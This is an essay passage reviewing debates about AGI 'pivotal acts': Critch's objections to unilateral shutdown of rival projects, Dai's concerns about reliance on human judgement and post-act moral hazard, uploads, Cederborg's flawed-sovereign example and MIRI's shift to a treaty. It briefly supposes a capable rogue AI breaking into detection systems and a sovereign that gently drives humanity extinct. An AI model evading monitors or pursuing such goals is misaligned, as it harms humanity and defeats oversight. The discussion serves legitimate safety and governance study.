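Even a project with a large lead might do harm by planning to use that lead. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, considers an institution that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. His definition of force includes hacking, threats, media campaigns and tiny robots that destroy hardware, even if nobody gets hurt.

He predicts that such an institution would have to hire people who accept a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Other organizations would stop cooperating with it, and its own staff would come to distrust each other as it grew. If it acquired a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to act rashly before anyone could stop it. Competitors would hear about the plan, perhaps from former staff, and would fear for their property and even their safety. That fear would make them race harder, which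 would shrink the lead the plan depends on.

Critch accepts that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. But he denies that the first project must therefore stop them itself. A company can show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders long before it has AGI, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The Riemann proof is a good example, since a week earlier forecasters had expected it around 2035. Critch even supports developing ways to destroy hardware running an out-of-control AI, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to do it.

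Critch's alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is to reach a pivotal outcome through many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Companies and states would each build and install different parts. Critch assumes for the sake of argument that this would be enough to make the world safe, and he doesn't predict that people will manage to coordinate. He argues that gradual, shared change would be safer and cause less alarm than one laboratory trying to change the whole world.

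Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking what "way more secure" meant, who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI) as his own example of a pivotal act to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He argued that Critch's version might sound gentler only because it was vague.

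Another commenter pointed out that engineers can already build systems that are very hard to hack, using simple hardware that cannot run outside code. Someone else replied that a detector for rogue AI couldn't be that simple, because it would have to process huge amounts of data from unsafe machines and accept regular updates, which would give a capable AI many ways to break in. A false alarm could also lead to an attack on equipment in another country.

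Critch's objection applies most clearly to acts that disable rivals. An institution could plan to upload researchers without planning to attack anyone, though its competitors might still worry about what the uploads would do next. His predictions about hiring, distrust and racing are plausible, but he offers no historical case to show how large the effects would be. He gives a project good reason to consider the harm its intentions could do even before it has any AGI, but he doesn't establish that a shared process could succeed in time.

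Yudkowsky's questions show that Critch's example would need surveillance and enforcement on a scale many countries would resist, but not that every shared process would need the same. They also don't address the harm from planning a unilateral act. One reader of Critch's first post thought the biggest disagreement was over whether institutions such as the United Nations could be persuaded to act. People who expect these institutions to be persuadable generally see no need for a unilateral pivotal act. The reader wrote that to people who don't, "Humanity should do X" is "not a plan".

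## What happens after the pivotal act

Even if a project has a large lead, a tool that is safe enough, and an act that works, the tool's owners still have to decide what to do after the tool stops. Dai wrote in his 2019 post that he was confused about how the Pivotal Tool story works once the act is over. He thought people would probably need several more years or decades to solve alignment fully and end the dependence on human safety, and he couldn't see how the act would create a safe environment for that work.

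One commenter thought that if the pivotal act stopped every hostile superintelligence from arising, researchers could spend decades on alignment in a much safer world. Dai agreed that the world would be safer but doubted that it would be much safer. The project would own an extremely powerful AI that takes human commands, and many people and governments would want to get hold of it. He added that the project would have badly destabilized world politics by acting alone, and he asked what the next steps would be.

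The commenter replied that an act that doesn't improve the odds enough may not count as pivotal. That is true by definition, but it doesn't help the project, because if the odds depend on what the owners do afterwards, nobody can tell whether an act is pivotal without knowing what they will do.

The commenter also suspected that Arbital's examples were only for teaching. Dai thought they were realistic and that MIRI, or at least Yudkowsky, would consider carrying them out with a safe and powerful task AGI.

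### How good people could go wrong

This could end badly even if the owners mean well. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai compared people to machine learning systems, which often fail under distributional shift and on adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a system's weaknesses. He saw no reason to think human values were free of such weaknesses. Even an AI that is trying to help could trigger them by accident.

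An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. Their values might then give essentially random answers, or no longer apply at all. An AI might also offer options that part of a person can't resist, like much more addictive versions of video games or social media. Or users might ask it for help with a moral question and get an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

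The design of the tool affects some of these dangers. A behaviorist genie, which knows little about human minds, would probably be bad at inventing irresistible arguments. An oracle could be very good at it, since people would ask it for arguments. But no design removes the danger of sudden power, because a pivotal act is a use of sudden power. A corrigible AI also accepts mistaken corrections, so it can't protect its users from their own bad judgement.

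Dai has suggested two kinds of remedy. AI could support the safeguards people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection, or people could hand power to new AIs designed from the start to be safer than humans. Handing over power would turn the Pivotal Tool story into something like the Sovereign Singleton. Neither remedy is well developed. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page is a stub, and Dai wrote the four posts at the top of its list.

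### David Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputed Dai's High rating for reliance on human safety. He thought it should be low, although he found the row confusing in general. He was imagining highly competent, safety-conscious developers who would use the tool for an act or series of acts that prevented the problems Dai described.

Another commenter answered that careful developers don't make the plan *rely* on human judgement any less. They only make that judgement less likely to fail. A simple model separates the two. Let f be the probability that the users' judgement fails badly, and r the probability that such a failure ruins the outcome. Then

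risk from human judgement = f × r

Suppose r is 90% for a Pivotal Tool. The risk is then 4.5% with careful users, for whom f is 5%, and 45% with careless users, for whom f is 50%. Dai's row is about r, which is the same in both cases, while Krueger's developers lower f. If r were only 10%, as it might be for a sovereign that no longer takes orders, replacing the careful users with careless ones would raise the risk only from 0.5% to 5%. The users' character therefore matters most in the story rated High.

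The reply doesn't fully answer the second part of Krueger's objection. If the act prevented later failures of judgement from doing harm, it would lower r as well. But the reply doesn't describe an act that would do this, and shutting down rivals wouldn't, because the owners would still have the tool.

Arbital calls the resulting temptation moral hazard. With a sovereign, the danger comes mainly during development, when the programmers may not yet have much more power than anyone else. With a task AGI, the temptation lasts as long as people use it. The period after the act is therefore especially dangerous, since the users have just seen the tool work and can give it another order.

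### The stable period

MIRI's 2017 strategy leaves the work that worried Dai for the stable period after the pivotal act. Decision-makers could then improve their judgement and reasoning, and researchers could solve the full alignment problem for autonomous AGI. MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to lock in their own idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing it and in carrying it out. It therefore wanted to end the immediate danger first and leave irreversible decisions for later. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call a similar idea the Long Reflection.

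This explains why people need the time, but not how they would keep the period stable. MIRI wanted a trustworthy project to build the AGI, but it didn't believe that any existing project met all its conditions. Even a project that met them would need some way to stay trustworthy as its staff changed and governments put pressure on it.

In a 2022 LessWrong discussion, one participant complained that people were using "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Another replied that such a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time. If the plan will succeed provided humanity survives six years after AGI arrives, six years is enough. Without such a plan, the act has to let people extend the delay for as long as they need. The first participant said that this seemed to be news to the people they had raised it with in person.

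An open-ended delay is safer if nobody knows how long alignment will take, but it is harder to maintain. The difficulty depends heavily on which act the project chooses.

### Seventeen hours or twenty years

Suppose the remaining research takes 20 years at normal human speed. Uploaded researchers running 10,000 times faster would need

20 × 8,766 hours ÷ 10,000 ≈ 17.5 hours

If they started at 6 p.m., they would finish at about 11:30 the next morning. A project that instead shuts down its rivals and leaves the research to ordinary people has to keep the world safe for 20 calendar years.

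The project has to guard a powerful AI for 20 years. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody steals it, the owners misuse it, or the ban on rival projects breaks down. The chance of lasting all 20 years is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the project fails about a third of the time. For a 90% chance of success, the yearly risk has to be about 0.5% or less. At 2% a year, the chance of the same outside dangers occurring during the uploads' 17.5 hours would be only about 0.004%.

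But the uploads still live through 20 years, in a situation no human mind has ever been in. They can quarrel, form factions or slowly change their values. If each *subjective* year carries a 2% chance of a disastrous change of this kind, their chance of failure is again about a third, however fast they run.

The uploads' speed also makes them hard to supervise. Their operators would have less than a day to follow 20 years of work by fifty people. The operators could trust the results or spend calendar time checking them. If checking took five years, somebody would have to keep the world stable in the meantime, and the uploads would lose much of their advantage.

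People on the Effective Altruism Forum have debated a more extreme case, in which uploads also become superintelligent. One warned that even the nicest person, left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that no one gets far ahead. That seems sensible, but it would use up some of the time that uploading was meant to save. Others thought uploads would still be safer than a superintelligence built by machine learning, since they would think and act more like people.

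Both acts still rely on the people involved. Uploading shifts much of that reliance from the tool's owners to the researchers, while shutting down rivals spreads it over two decades of owners and governments.

### Pressure from within

Even with no rivals left, the people in control may be in a hurry to launch a sovereign. They might want to move quickly because people are dying of diseases it could cure, for instance, or because one faction expects to lose power if it waits. Thomas Cederborg, writing on LessWrong, calls this internal time pressure.

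Cederborg gives an example with very generous assumptions. A man called Dave launches a limited AI with the approval of the UN Security Council. The AI permanently shuts down all competing projects and ensures that any AI sovereign that people build later will pursue exactly the goal they choose. A global electorate will choose the goal, but internal pressure leaves very little time to decide. Of the many goals under discussion, only one has a hidden flaw.

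That proposal represents what each person wants as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It rescales the functions so that they all have the same variance, then has the AI maximize their sum. In Cederborg's example, the resulting sovereign would build a successor that gently reduces both suffering and the population. People would live very good lives, often for centuries, and nobody would feel pressured, but humanity would be extinct after a few dozen generations.

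The flaw is obvious once somebody explains it, but Dave's AI won't. To keep it safe, Dave restricted it to a few well-defined tasks, which don't include discussing what a sovereign should aim for. The final safeguard is an idealized version of a human mind that can veto the launch. The method for producing this mind happens to make it very anxious and reluctant to object, so it allows the launch.

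John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to Cederborg's terminology, saying an act that doesn't provide ample time isn't pivotal. Another commenter pointed out that Arbital counts uploading as pivotal even though the uploads might fail. Cederborg changed his title anyway, partly because "pivotal" implied that launching such an AI would be good.

The example shows that the tool's owners can shut down rivals and still not have plenty of time. It assumes severe internal pressure, so it can't show how likely such pressure is. It also shows that the restrictions that make the tool safer can prevent it from helping with the question its owners most need to answer.

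### Getting the time by agreement

In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, world powers agree to limit AI before anyone has a tool capable of a pivotal act. Governments still have to maintain the agreement for the years researchers need to solve alignment. But no project has such a tool for others to seize, and nobody has just changed the world by force. If one country breaks the rules, the others can respond. These differences fit Dai's rating of Medium for reliance on human safety, compared with High for the Pivotal Tool.

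Of Dai's five stories, only the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver assumes strong global coordination, and the hard part is getting countries to agree. A Pivotal Tool project avoids that problem at first but may face it after the act, when it needs other countries to accept what it has done. Critch's objection to unilateral acts suggests that they will have more reason to be hostile by then.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy the year before because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. The release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's policy goal became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understand it far better and can keep it away from malicious or careless actors. It kept some technical research but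 expected to give policy and communications higher priority. In a 2025 book for general readers, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued for a globally enforced halt.

The new strategy, like the old one, is to end the immediate danger first and then take the time to decide what comes next. But it relies on a treaty to end the danger, whereas MIRI's old strategy relied on a task-directed AGI. On Arbital's list, a task AGI uploads researchers as its pivotal act, but Yudkowsky and Soares now want people to enhance human intelligence during the halt, perhaps by uploading, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

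### Dai's case against the race

Dai returned to his old disagreement with Yudkowsky in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (December 2025). He argued that MIRI's plan around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be fairly easy.

He gave five reasons. MIRI would have relied on its own metaethics, a theory of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, although philosophers still disagree about this. A small team could easily have missed safety problems that are hard to recognize or explain. The plan was pointless if the team was too cautious to launch without finding them all, and reckless if it would have launched anyway. Success would have given a small group enormous power. Most people would not have trusted the group with it if they had known about the plan. The plan also encouraged others to join the race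 and made it harder for people calling for a pause to get attention.

The 2013 plan was for a sovereign, but in the comments Dai explained how his case would change for a task AI. He would put less weight on metaethics, although the system would still depend on some philosophy, such as decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. He would put more weight on the lack of a good task. Burning all the GPUs wouldn't work, he wrote, because everyone would start building new ones the next day. He thought Yudkowsky's real task, which he had kept secret, probably had similar problems. Dai's other arguments applied unchanged.

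"The next day" somewhat understates the delay. Advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories, and an act that destroyed those as well would make the delay longer. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that a moratorium could physically last as long as necessary, since "GPUs don't grow on trees", and that the obstacles were political. They suggested that task AIs could help enforce it by improving cybersecurity and the monitoring of computing hardware. Ongoing enforcement would work better than a single act, but the tool's owners would be using it for years instead of for one job, with the moral hazard that involves.

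On 7 December 2025, while discussing when MIRI gave up on the sovereign, Dai posted a history of MIRI's strategy that he had generated with Perplexity, an AI search service. The history links to his 2019 post. It dates Yudkowsky's Arbital page on task-directed AGI to 9 June 2015 and places the shift in thinking at about that time, more than two years before MIRI officially announced the new strategy in November 2017.

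Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, thought Dai was comparing the plan with an option that didn't exist. Byrnes argued that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, a large international project would also rely on disputed philosophy, overlook hidden problems and put a few people within reach of enormous power. He said that showing a plan is very bad isn't enough when every alternative might be worse. Dai preferred to slow AI down while using methods such as embryo selection to produce more geniuses who could work on the problem. Byrnes objected that most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety, so having more of them might speed everything up.

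Another participant said the international ban that MIRI now wants would count as a pivotal act. Arbital's definition allows this, since it doesn't require an AI or a single project. But most of Dai's arguments don't apply to an open agreement between governments, because it wouldn't depend on secrecy or give one team control of a powerful AI, and other people could find its mistakes.

The longest exchange was about how sure a team would need to be before using a task AI. One commenter said they would want the plan to go ahead, perhaps even to the point of burning the GPUs, if the team had a real solution, repeated checking and a "sane and moral process" for governance. Dai doubted that a small team working quickly and in secret could have such a process, and he also distrusted the team's checking. Cryptographers have published security proofs for widely used systems, and some of those systems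 proved insecure years later because an assumption was wrong, even though the whole field had been free to look for errors. He would feel better about a task AI if thousands of leading researchers had examined it for years or decades.

The commenter replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure. They also thought nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai wouldn't endorse even that, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and everyone else as evil or reckless.
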